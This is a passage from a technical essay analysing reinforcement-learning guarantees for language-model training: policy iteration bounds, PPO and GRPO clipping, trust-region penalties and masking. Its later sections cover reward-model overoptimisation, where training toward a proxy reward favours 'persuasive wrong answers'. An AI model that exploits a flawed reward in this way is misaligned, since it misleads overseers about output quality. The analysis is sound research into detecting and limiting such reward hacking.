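A separate theorem bounds the gap to the best policy after many rounds. It assumes that every policy produced keeps visiting the state–action pairs that the best policy uses. Suppose each of those pairs gets at least 1 per cent of the discounted time, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so returns can reach 10. To guarantee a gap below 1, the theorem then requires about 288 million rounds and estimates accurate to about 3.5 billionths. Like Kakade and Langford's bound, it mainly shows that the process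 converges towards a good policy.

### Tests with a known environment

Eshwar and colleagues first tested the methods on problems small enough to check the inequality everywhere. In the inventory problem, a shop holds up to 49 items and decides each day how many to order. An item costs 5 and sells for 10, and each unsold item costs 1 a day to store. The learner had to represent 2,500 values with 50 random features. Over 500 runs of 50 rounds, reliable policy iteration had the highest average final return and the smallest spread, ahead of TRPO and a method that fits values by regression. In one run, the regression method's estimates rose above what the best policy could earn. Reliable policy iteration also did better than approximate versions of conservative and safe policy iteration in a later comparison.

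The second problem was a 50-state chain like the one Metelli and colleagues used, where only two states give a reward. According to the paper's introduction, the conservative variant learned more slowly there but often found better final policies. Greedy updates did better on the first problem, where rewards came every day, but two problems are too few to show that the frequency of rewards determines which kind of update works better.

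### Enforcing the inequality from samples

With a large network, we can't check the inequality for every state and action, and we usually don't know the probabilities in the backup. The first sampled version trains the network towards high estimates but penalises any estimate above the backup computed from a single recorded transition. It also replaces the previous round's estimate with a fixed minimum, so the proof that the lower bound never decreases no longer applies.

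Training on single transitions causes a further problem. Suppose an action gives a reward of −100 one time in 20 and 0 otherwise, so its true value is −5. Raising the estimate from −5 towards 0 increases the credit on every sample but the penalty on only one in 20. If the penalty has ten times the weight of the credit, the training loss is lowest at 0, an overestimate of 5. With 30 times the weight, it is lowest at −100. Eshwar and colleagues correctly show that the sampled penalty is never smaller than the intended one, but this doesn't prevent overestimates, because the estimate that minimizes the loss depends on how fast the penalty grows as the estimate rises.

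The version published in 2026 avoids this by adding the penalty to the usual squared error. Squared error alone is lowest at the average backup, and the penalty only pushes estimates down, so a network that could fit each estimate separately would not exceed that average. The proof requires the inequality to hold in every state the policy can reach, but the training target is for it to hold 75 per cent of the time. The training procedure doubles the penalty's weight when the rate is below that target and halves it otherwise.

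The estimates still mostly worked as intended in CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. Over 25 runs with the first sampled version, the estimate stayed below the measured return for 99.2 per cent of training, compared with 22.8 per cent for DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, and 46.9 per cent for PPO. These figures are based on averages over starting positions, so the estimates could still have been too high for some states.

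Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Policy Iteration*, varied the size of the network. With two layers of eight units, the reliable version of DQN reached a final return of 85.4 out of a possible 99.3, against 42.4 for ordinary DQN and 89.8 for PPO. Of the four methods tested at that size, the reliable version took the longest to first solve the task. With 256 units per layer, it reached 98.9, against 75.0 for ordinary DQN and 99.3 for PPO.

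Overestimation did much less harm in a similar task with continuous controls. DDPG, which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value, regularly overestimated its returns. It still finished slightly ahead of the reliable version at four of the six network sizes, although that version usually learned faster.

Eshwar and colleagues compared DDPG with the reliable version, over five runs each, on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. The table gives the average final return and its standard deviation.

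| Robot | DDPG | Reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 257.6 ± 9.7 | 270.9 ± 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 564.8 ± 64.7 | 632.0 ± 50.4 |
| Walker2d | 200.3 ± 34.1 | 319.9 ± 17.1 |
| Ant | 182.8 ± 7.6 | 208.2 ± 73.5 |

The gain for Walker2d is large. For Ant, the spread between runs is nearly three times the difference between the two methods. The methods performed similarly on a fifth robot, Swimmer. The experiments suggest that the penalty is a useful addition to DDPG, but they can't show that the guarantee still holds under sampling, because the tested algorithm drops two of the conditions the guarantee depends on.

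### Pessimism about untried actions

Developers who train from a fixed dataset use low estimates for a different reason. They can't try out the new policy during training, so nothing corrects an overestimate of an action that the dataset rarely contains. Pessimistic methods lower each estimate, and lower it more when less data supports it. Suppose one action averaged 0.75 over four attempts and another averaged 0.70 over 400. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of attempts, leaves 0.25 and 0.65, so the learner chooses the second action, even though the first may be better.

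If the markdowns are large enough that no policy's estimated return $\hat J$ exceeds its true return, and the learner picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest estimate, then for any other policy $\pi$

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) - \text{shortfall of the estimate for } \pi.$$

If $\pi$ is the policy that collected the data, the data covers its actions well. Its estimated value then falls only a little short of its true value, and the new policy can't be much worse than $\pi$. Reliable policy iteration also limits the loss by the old policy's shortfall, but there the shortfall comes from what the network can represent, so collecting more data may not reduce it.

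The sampled version of reliable policy iteration penalises only the state–action pairs in its data, so the network's estimates for untried actions are unpenalised extrapolations. Pessimistic methods are designed to handle untried actions, but they need a measure of how much data supports each estimate. Counting attempts works when there are few states and actions. With a large network, the same state rarely appears twice, so developers use substitutes such as the disagreement between several networks, which can be small even where all of them are wrong.

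## Do the algorithms that train language models keep the guarantee?

Developers train most language models with PPO or its descendant GRPO. Both algorithms maximise the surrogate objective from trust-region theory, but neither subtracts the penalty needed to guarantee improvement or keeps its value estimates below the true values. They rely instead on clipping, which applies to each token separately.

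### PPO and GRPO, step by step

A round begins when the rollout policy $\mu$ writes a batch of responses and a reward model or checker scores them. For each token $y_t$, which follows the text $s_t$, PPO needs an estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ and a ratio

$$w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t|s_t)}{\mu(y_t|s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that training is updating. A ratio of 1.1 means that the update has made the token 10 per cent more likely. PPO then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average, over all tokens in the batch, of

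$$\min\big(w_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

The clip function returns the closest number to $w_t$ between $1-c$ and $1+c$, where $c$ is typically 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage, making it more likely raises the objective until $w_t$ reaches 1.2. Beyond that the objective is flat, so the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.8. Taking the minimum ensures that clipping never blocks a correction. For example, if a token with a positive advantage has become so unlikely that $w_t$ is below 0.8, making it more likely again still raises the objective.

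At the start of a round, $\pi$ and $\mu$ have the same weights, so (numerical differences aside) every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing on the first gradient step. Clipping matters because developers reuse each batch for further steps, after $\pi$ has changed. In one set of tests, Qi and colleagues took four gradient steps on each batch of 512 responses.

PPO normally gets its advantages from a second network that predicts values. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, replaces that network with the group average described earlier. With $G$ responses to a prompt, every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage:

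$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j.$$

The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, a step that Qi and colleagues leave out.

With 16 responses to a prompt that the model solves half the time, the group average has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{16} = 0.125$. An error in the average shifts all 16 advantages equally, so on average it doesn't change the direction of the update. Giving every token in a response the same advantage causes larger errors. If a model makes its only mistake in the last line of a 500-token solution, every correct token before it also gets an advantage of about −0.5, although most of those tokens have a true advantage near zero. These errors average out over many responses, since the same correct steps also occur in successful solutions, but each update still contains many of them. On a harder prompt that the model solves 5 per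 cent of the time, 44 per cent of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, so all their advantages are zero.

### Why clipping is not a trust region

At a given point in a text, the total variation between $\pi$ and $\mu$ is half the average of $|w-1|$ over tokens drawn from $\mu$. PPO checks $|w_t-1|$ only for the one token that was sampled from $\mu$. Qi and colleagues call this a noisy single-sample estimate of the average, and they give two examples of how it goes wrong.

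Suppose an update would raise a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio would be 100, so clipping removes the token's gradient once its probability passes 0.00012, even though the full change would move only about 0.01 of the probability. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.808, just inside the limit, so clipping leaves its gradient in place. This second change moves 0.19 of the probability, about 19 times as much.

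The tokens that clipping most often affects include numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since", which can change the direction of an argument. When Qi and colleagues removed the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned considerably faster.

Clipping also doesn't limit how far a token's probability can move. Once the token's ratio passes 1.2, its own gradient becomes zero, but the gradients from other tokens change the same parameters and can push the ratio further.

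The gap between PPO's behaviour and its theory was apparent before developers widely used PPO to train language models. In *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?* (2018), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such algorithms often deviated from what their theory predicted in how they estimated gradients and values and how they enforced trust regions.

### The penalty for a long response

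The trust-region bound for discounted returns has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator of its penalty, so the penalty is infinite without discounting. Responses of at most $T$ tokens need a separate bound, but its proof uses the same idea. Let the score be between 0 and 1, and let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between $\pi$ and $\mu$ at any point in any response. Let $g_t(s)$ be the average advantage of $\pi$'s choice at position $t$ after text $s$, computed from $\mu$'s values.

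1. Advantages lie between −1 and 1, and the two policies' token probabilities differ by at most $2D$ when added up over the vocabulary. So $g_t$ is at most $2D$ in size.
2. Each earlier token gives the two policies a chance of at most $D$ to part. By position $t$, their distributions over texts therefore differ by at most $(t-1)D$ in total variation.
3. The true gain averages $g_t$ over texts that $\pi$ writes, and the surrogate averages it over texts that $\mu$ writes. Swapping one for the other changes the average by at most $2 \times 2D \times (t-1)D$.

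Adding up $4(t-1)D^2$ over all $T$ positions gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge L - 2T(T-1)D^2,$$

where $L$ is the gain that the surrogate predicts. If $K$ is the largest KL divergence at any token, Pinsker's inequality gives $D^2 \le K/2$, and the penalty is at most $T(T-1)K$.

Doubling the length of a response roughly quadruples the penalty. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate a penalty of 1,677 for a response of 4,096 tokens and a $K$ of 0.0001, even though the score can't change by more than 1. At that length, $K$ would have to be under $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to bring the penalty below 1.

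### Do tighter bounds rescue the guarantee?

The second step of the proof is loose because it assumes that every token adds the full $D$ to the distance between the two policies. KL divergences give a tighter bound. They add up from token to token, so the KL between the two distributions over texts at position $t$ is at most $(t-1)K$. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation is at most $\sqrt{(t-1)K/2}$, which grows only with the square root of the length. The penalty becomes $\tfrac43 T^{3/2}K$, or 35 with the same numbers.

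Li and colleagues lower the bound further by using $K_{\text{resp}}$, the KL divergence between the two policies' complete responses. The penalty is then at most $2T\sqrt{K\,K_{\text{resp}}}$, which is 8.2 when $K_{\text{resp}}$ is 0.01. If the developer also knows that total variation is at most 0.005 at any token and 0.05 over the whole response, the penalty is at most $4 \times 4096 \times 0.005 \times 0.05$, or 4.1.

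| How the bound measures drift | Growth with length | Penalty from KL alone | Penalty with total variation known too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, added token by token | $T^2$ | 1,677 | 839 |
| The same, capped at its maximum of 1 | $T$, once the cap applies | 114 | 80 |
| KL, added token by token | $T^{3/2}$ | 35 | 25 |
| Divergence of the whole response | $T$ | 8.2 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues claim "the first non-vacuous monotonic improvement guarantees" for long responses, but these figures don't support the claim. A penalty of 4.1 is about 400 times smaller than 1,677, but it's still more than a score between 0 and 1 can change. A one-line argument gives a tighter bound in their own example. If the two policies' complete responses differ by 0.05 in total variation, the average score can't change by more than 0.05. Their bound would certify a gain only if the surrogate exceeded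 4.1, which is more than 80 times the largest possible gain.

The bounds become informative when steps are smaller. The $T^{3/2}$ penalty falls below 1 once $K$ is under $2.9 \times 10^{-6}$, a limit about 50 times looser than the classical one. But for an update with a predicted gain of one percentage point to be guaranteed to improve the policy, the penalty must be below 0.01, so $K$ must be under $2.9 \times 10^{-8}$. In their experiments, Li and colleagues allowed a KL of 0.05 per token, more than 17,000 times the $2.9 \times 10^{-6}$ limit. Sharpening the constants wouldn't help much. Since the expected score after any token lies between 0 and 1, the first step of the proof can use $D$ instead of $2D$, which halves every penalty in the table but still leaves the smallest at about 2.

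Qi and colleagues prove another bound whose penalty is four times the expected total variation, summed over the tokens of a response. This penalty is easier to estimate, because it needs only an average over responses sampled from $\mu$. However, the bound can only limit the loss and can never certify an improvement. With scores between 0 and 1, moving a given amount of probability at one token adds at most that amount to the surrogate, so the predicted gain is never more than a quarter of the penalty.

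### Dropping whole responses

Every bound in the table requires a limit on the largest divergence at any text the model could reach, and a small average divergence doesn't guarantee that limit. If two policies have a KL of 1 after one text that appears in one in a million responses, and agree everywhere else, the KL over the whole response is only 0.000001. Ignoring the gradients of individual bad tokens doesn't limit the largest divergence either, because it leaves the two policies as far apart as before.

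Li and colleagues propose Trust Region Masking, which removes a whole response from the batch if the KL at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. The system can compute each KL exactly if it has stored the rollout policy's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that masking doesn't restore the guarantee. Their theorem requires the threshold to hold at every reachable text, and if it does, there is nothing to mask. If it fails at any of them, the bound doesn't apply, however many responses the system drops. They therefore use the share of responses the system keeps as a test of the condition, and recommend keeping it above 70 per cent. They also prove a bound that doesn't need the condition. It subtracts two terms from the surrogate: the share of responses rejected, which is 0.3 at 70 per cent acceptance, and the total variation over whole responses. Since the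 true gain can't exceed that total variation, this bound can certify an improvement only when the surrogate is larger than the true gain.

Masking also rejects long responses more often than short ones. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, the method rejects about 5 per cent of 500-token responses, 34 per cent of 4,096-token ones and 80 per cent of 16,000-token ones. Difficult problems often need long solutions, so Li and colleagues offer variants that average the error over a response's tokens, but these have a weaker guarantee.

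### Why two engines disagree about the same model

The program that writes responses (the sampling engine) and the one that computes updates (the training engine) produce different results even with identical weights. Computers round after each addition, so a sum depends on the order of its terms, and the two engines add in different orders. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from the left gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Sampling engines also often store intermediate results at lower precision than training engines do.

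Mixture-of-experts models can magnify these differences because they rank their many subnetworks for each token and use only the top few. When two subnetworks are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model uses. Li and colleagues describe a token's probability jumping between 0.9 and 0.001 as a result. Large systems also sample and train at the same time, so responses may come from weights that are several updates old.

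PPO handles such jumps badly. Suppose the sampling engine gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training engine gives it 0.9, so that the ratio is 900. If the response failed, the minimum in PPO's objective selects the unclipped term, and the token's gradient is 900 times its normal size because of a rounding difference. (Li and colleagues print the two probabilities the other way round, which would give a ratio of about 0.001.)

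The proof of monotone improvement also assumes that the policy can be left unchanged with no penalty. With two engines, there may be no weights that make $\pi$ equal to $\mu$, so the penalty can be positive even before the first update.

Weighting whole responses removes the bias. The identity

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t\Big]$$

is exact as long as $\mu$ gives some probability to everything that $\pi$ might write. It needs no penalty, because it treats the response as a single action. The usual surrogate adds up the effects of the separate ratios and ignores how they multiply, which is the error that the penalty has to cover.

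Weighting each response by the product of its token ratios removes bias but adds variance. Suppose each token's ratio is 1.05 or 0.95 with equal probability, which is a KL of about 0.00125 per token. The average squared weight is 3.5 for a 500-token response and about 28,000 for a 4,096-token one, so it would take roughly 28,000 of the longer responses from $\mu$ to match the precision of one from $\pi$. If the ratios were closer to 1 and the KL were 0.0001, it would take between two and three. Capping the weights reduces the variance but brings back some bias. When Qi and colleagues capped token weights at 3, training collapsed sooner than without the cap.

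### Does limiting the distance make training more stable?

Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, replaces the ratio with a measure of distance. It blocks a token's gradient if the update would move the token's probability further from its value under $\mu$ and the estimated total variation or KL at that position exceeds a threshold. The simplest estimate is the change in the sampled token's probability, which is 0.0099 and 0.19 for the two earlier examples. A threshold of 0.15, which they used in small tests, allows the first change and blocks the second. The threshold of 0.2 in most of their larger runs allows both. The estimate can miss large shifts. If the sampled token's probability stays at 0.5 while the other half moves from one alternative to another, the estimate is zero but the true total variation is 0.5.

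To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes. A stable method should approach 100 per cent on these problems, and DPPO came close. Two methods without a trust region collapsed, as did MiniRL, a PPO variant that clipped relative to probabilities the training engine had recomputed instead of those the sampling engine had used. DPPO also collapsed when they made the same change to it.

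They then looked for the smallest change that would stabilize an unconstrained method. Blocking an update only when the response had a negative advantage and the token's probability had fallen by more than 0.5 kept training stable, but a limit of 0.8 did not. At most 0.5 per cent of updates exceeded the stricter limit. Because the experiment changed nothing else, this is good evidence that a few very large changes cause the collapse.

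Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO and with CISPO, which caps weights but blocks no updates, in larger runs on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. Their plots of scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, show that DPPO learned faster and finished higher in all five set-ups. GRPO collapsed in one set-up and CISPO in another.

Li and colleagues tested masking on Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, and likewise show AIME 2025 scores only as curves. PPO clipping led to more disagreement between the engines than token weighting without clipping did. Masking kept training stable when it limited the maximum KL per token to 0.05, and also when it limited the average to 0.001. When these limits were doubled, each failed on its own, but the two worked when combined.

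*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) changes the policy inside the objective instead of blocking updates. At each token position, it replaces the new distribution with the closest one whose KL from the old distribution is within a limit. This adjusted distribution is a weighted geometric average of the old and new ones. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 and one alternative takes up the rest, a KL limit of 0.038 would bring it back to about 0.95. Storing five to ten likely tokens at each position is enough to cover 99.999 per cent of the probability. The limit applies only to the adjusted distribution, so the network's own output can still exceed it. An extra term in the objective pulls the output back towards the limit but doesn't guarantee that it gets there.

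Becker and colleagues compared TROLL with clipping under five algorithms, which differ in how they calculate advantages or combine tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems Qwen3-8B solved, both on questions held out from the training set and on a collection of other mathematics tests.

| Algorithm | Held-out, clipping | Held-out, TROLL | Other tests, clipping | Other tests, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
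| GRPO | 64.0 | 69.1 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| Dr.GRPO | 65.3 | 67.4 | 54.9 | 54.6 |
| PPO | 60.2 | 71.5 | 50.8 | 59.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 57.8 |
| GSPO | 0.0 | 70.6 | 0.0 | 58.0 |

GSPO, which clips whole responses, collapsed completely without TROLL. For GRPO, the gain was five points on held-out questions but only one point on the other tests. TROLL adjusted roughly as many tokens as clipping blocked, so its advantage doesn't come from restraining more tokens. The experiments included no mixture-of-experts models, where disagreement between engines can be severe, and no models above 14 billion parameters.

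### What generalized PPO adds

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) puts many of these methods into one scheme, in which each method combines a measure of distance with a way of estimating it. PPO and GRPO use total variation and estimate it from the sampled token's ratio. DPPO's simplest version also uses total variation but estimates it from the change in the sampled token's probability.

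The accompanying theorem extends the trust-region bound to f-divergences, a large family of distances that each average some convex function of the ratio. Squared total variation is at most a constant times any suitable f-divergence, so that divergence can replace it in the penalty, but the replacement can only loosen the bound. The theorem is also limited to discounted returns, and its penalty is infinite for the undiscounted responses in the experiments. It helps to classify the methods but does not strengthen the guarantee for any of them.

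Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each combination. These are average scores on four mathematics competitions and four programming benchmarks:

| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2 | 28.3 |
| GRPO | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| CISPO | 30.5 | 51.3 |
| DAPO (clipping with a higher upper limit) | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| DPPO | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| Best new variant | 41.5 | 59.7 |

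The best variant multiplies the logarithm of a token's ratio by the token's old probability and limits the result to about 0.22. This lets a token with probability 0.0001 grow almost without restriction, and lets one with probability 0.99 fall to 0.79. Both changes from the DPPO paper would pass if Cai and colleagues had not also limited every method's ratios to between 0.5 and 10. The highest-scoring rule is therefore much more permissive than PPO's towards rare tokens. Given this result and Qi and colleagues' experiment with removing the clip for such tokens, some of the benefit of these newer trust regions probably comes from the updates they allow.

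### Stable training and proven improvement

None of these experiments tests for monotone improvement. They compare final scores and check whether training collapses, and a run can do well on both while many of its updates make the model worse. Becker and colleagues smooth their main curves over windows of 7 or 21 measurements, which could hide such drops. The gain from a single step is also too small to see. The best run in Cai and colleagues' table gained 33 points in mathematics over 400 training steps, or about 0.08 points per step, but a success rate of 50 per cent measured on a batch of 512 independent responses has a standard error of 2.2 points.

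The theoretical guarantee applies to each update separately, but only if the advantage estimates are correct and the steps are thousands of times smaller than those that work in practice. The case for limiting the distance between policies therefore rests on the experiments, which give strong evidence that the limit prevents collapse.

A trust region does not protect against a wrong reward. Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model against a learned reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges the responses. After 150 steps, DPPO had raised the length-adjusted win rate from 59 to 81 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for GRPO. Between steps 150 and 450, the reward under DPPO rose from 51 to 70, but the later models did worse on AlpacaEval, so Qi and colleagues report the step-150 model.

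## Does raising a learned reward raise the true one?

Several faults could have contributed to the decline of Qi and colleagues' chat model after step 150. To isolate the effect of a wrong reward, suppose that training evaluates and maximises the proxy reward perfectly, with no value errors or oversized steps.

### The covariance identity

Take a single prompt and treat each response $y$ as one action, with true reward $r(y)$ and proxy reward $\tilde r(y)$. The policy that maximises the average proxy minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy is

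$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda \tilde r(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

Exact soft updates with step size $\eta$ and no penalty produce the same policies, with $\lambda = k\eta$ after $k$ updates. A larger $\lambda$ can therefore mean either a weaker penalty or longer training without one.

The derivative of $\ln Z(\lambda)$ is the average proxy under $\pi_\lambda$, which gives

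$$\frac{d\pi_\lambda(y)}{d\lambda} = \pi_\lambda(y)\,\big(\tilde r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[\tilde r]\big).$$

A response gains probability when its proxy reward is above the current average. Multiplying both sides by $r(y)$ and adding up over responses gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r\tilde r] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\tilde r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,\tilde r).$$

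With the proxy in place of the true reward, the right-hand side becomes the proxy's variance, which is never negative, so the average proxy never falls. The true reward rises only while its covariance with the proxy is positive under the *current* policy. A developer who tests a reward model on the reference policy's responses learns the covariance at $\lambda = 0$ and nowhere else. (With many prompts, the rate is the average of the covariances within each prompt.)

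### Three kinds of answer

Suppose a model's answers to a question fall into three groups. Correct answers have a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0.8. Plain wrong answers get 0 on both. Persuasive wrong answers have a true reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 1. The reference policy gives correct answers 30 per cent of the time, plain wrong ones 69 per cent and persuasive wrong ones 1 per cent.

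| $\lambda$ | Correct | Plain wrong | Persuasive wrong | Average proxy | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 2.75 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 4.12 |

At first, correct answers gain most of the probability that plain wrong answers lose. The covariance in this example is the share of correct answers times the gap between 0.8 and the average proxy. It starts at $0.3 \times (0.8 - 0.25) = 0.165$ and reaches zero at $\lambda \approx 5.6$, when 89 per cent of answers are correct and the average proxy is 0.8. Beyond this, a correct answer scores below average on the proxy, so it has a negative advantage and training makes it less likely.

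A developer would get little warning from an ordinary test of the reward model. If they draw one correct and one wrong answer from the reference policy, the proxy scores the correct one higher 98.6 per cent of the time. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.96.

Persuasive wrong answers still overtake correct ones when they start out rarer, but at a larger $\lambda$. They do so at $\lambda = 17$ if they start at 1 per cent, and at $\lambda = 40$ if they start at 0.01 per cent.

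### Overoptimisation in trained models

Researchers had often noticed overoptimisation by 2022, but collecting enough human judgements to measure it carefully was too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

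The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty weight) depend on the proxy model and the method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak's height and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted their results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

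Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Adding a KL penalty to PPO made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL. The identity above implies this for exact training, because penalised optima and unpenalised soft updates lie on the same path. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may be sensitive to their settings.

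Later experiments found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 are used as the true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit in the KL. Correcting the objective for response length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

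The newest follow-up, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asks how much KL a given amount of preference data can support. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The reference policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, enough for 300,000 comparisons. The gain in true reward closely followed

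$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

The covariance identity gives the $\sqrt K$ part when the proxy is perfect and rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance then stays at $\sigma^2$ for every $\lambda$, so the average reward rises by $\lambda\sigma^2$. The KL grows at a rate of $\lambda$ times the proxy's variance, which integrates to $K = \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives a gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can do better under their assumptions.

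The $\ln M$ appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal rewards is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above their mean. Extra data therefore raises this limit very slowly. If every compared response were a possible answer to every prompt, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 10 per cent.

The proof assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model generalises from one response to similar ones. The proof also doesn't explain the decline Gao and colleagues measured, because the policy keeps its gain however large $K$ becomes in the case Aouad and colleagues construct to show that their limit can nearly be reached.

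### When does a KL penalty fail?

Errors that have nothing to do with the true reward can't cause a decline of the kind in the three-answer example. Write the proxy as $\tilde r = r + x$ and suppose that the error $x$ is independent of $r$ under the reference policy. The factor $e^{\lambda\tilde r}$ splits into $e^{\lambda r}e^{\lambda x}$, so the two remain independent under $\pi_\lambda$, and

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,\,r+x) = \mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r) \ge 0.$$

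Some of the KL goes toward selecting answers whose errors happen to raise the learned reward, but the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues make a similar argument for normally distributed rewards with independent noise, and conclude that the decline they saw in the true reward must have another cause. In the three-answer example, the error is −0.2 for correct answers and either 0 or 1 for wrong ones, so it depends heavily on whether the answer is correct.

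The argument also requires $Z(\lambda)$ to be finite. This fails when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. The average of $e^{\lambda x}$ is then infinite for every positive $\lambda$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL.

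Suppose the error exceeds $t$ in a fraction $1/t^2$ of responses. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them once in a hundred responses raises the average proxy by about 20, with a KL of only 0.08. (If the proxy were normally distributed, that KL would allow a gain of at most 0.4 standard deviations.) The same gain takes even less KL if the policy favors rarer responses with larger errors. Raising the frequency of errors above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also raises the average proxy by about 20, with a KL of 0.00015.

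If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, a KL near zero keeps the average true reward near its starting level. The "catastrophe" in the title is therefore a policy with an enormous proxy reward that is no better than the reference policy, though not much worse either. Kwa and colleagues note that other policies also have a high penalised score. Which policy a training run finds depends on how it searches, and they think the KL would more likely grow along with the reward.

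They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but found none that would raise the reward enough to justify the KL divergence required. For example, a policy that produced the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward for a KL divergence of 13. This suggests that the errors of those two models were light-tailed, though newer reward models may differ.

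A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure because no error can then be extreme. The true reward can still collapse, as it does in the three-answer example, where every reward lies between 0 and 1.

### A lower bound on the true gain

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want over familiar behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee. Let $\rho > 0$ be the correlation between true and proxy reward over the states and actions that a base policy $\pi_0$ visits, and let $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ be the two rewards' standard deviations there. Write $J$ and $\tilde J$ for the true and proxy returns, scaled to be averages per step. Then

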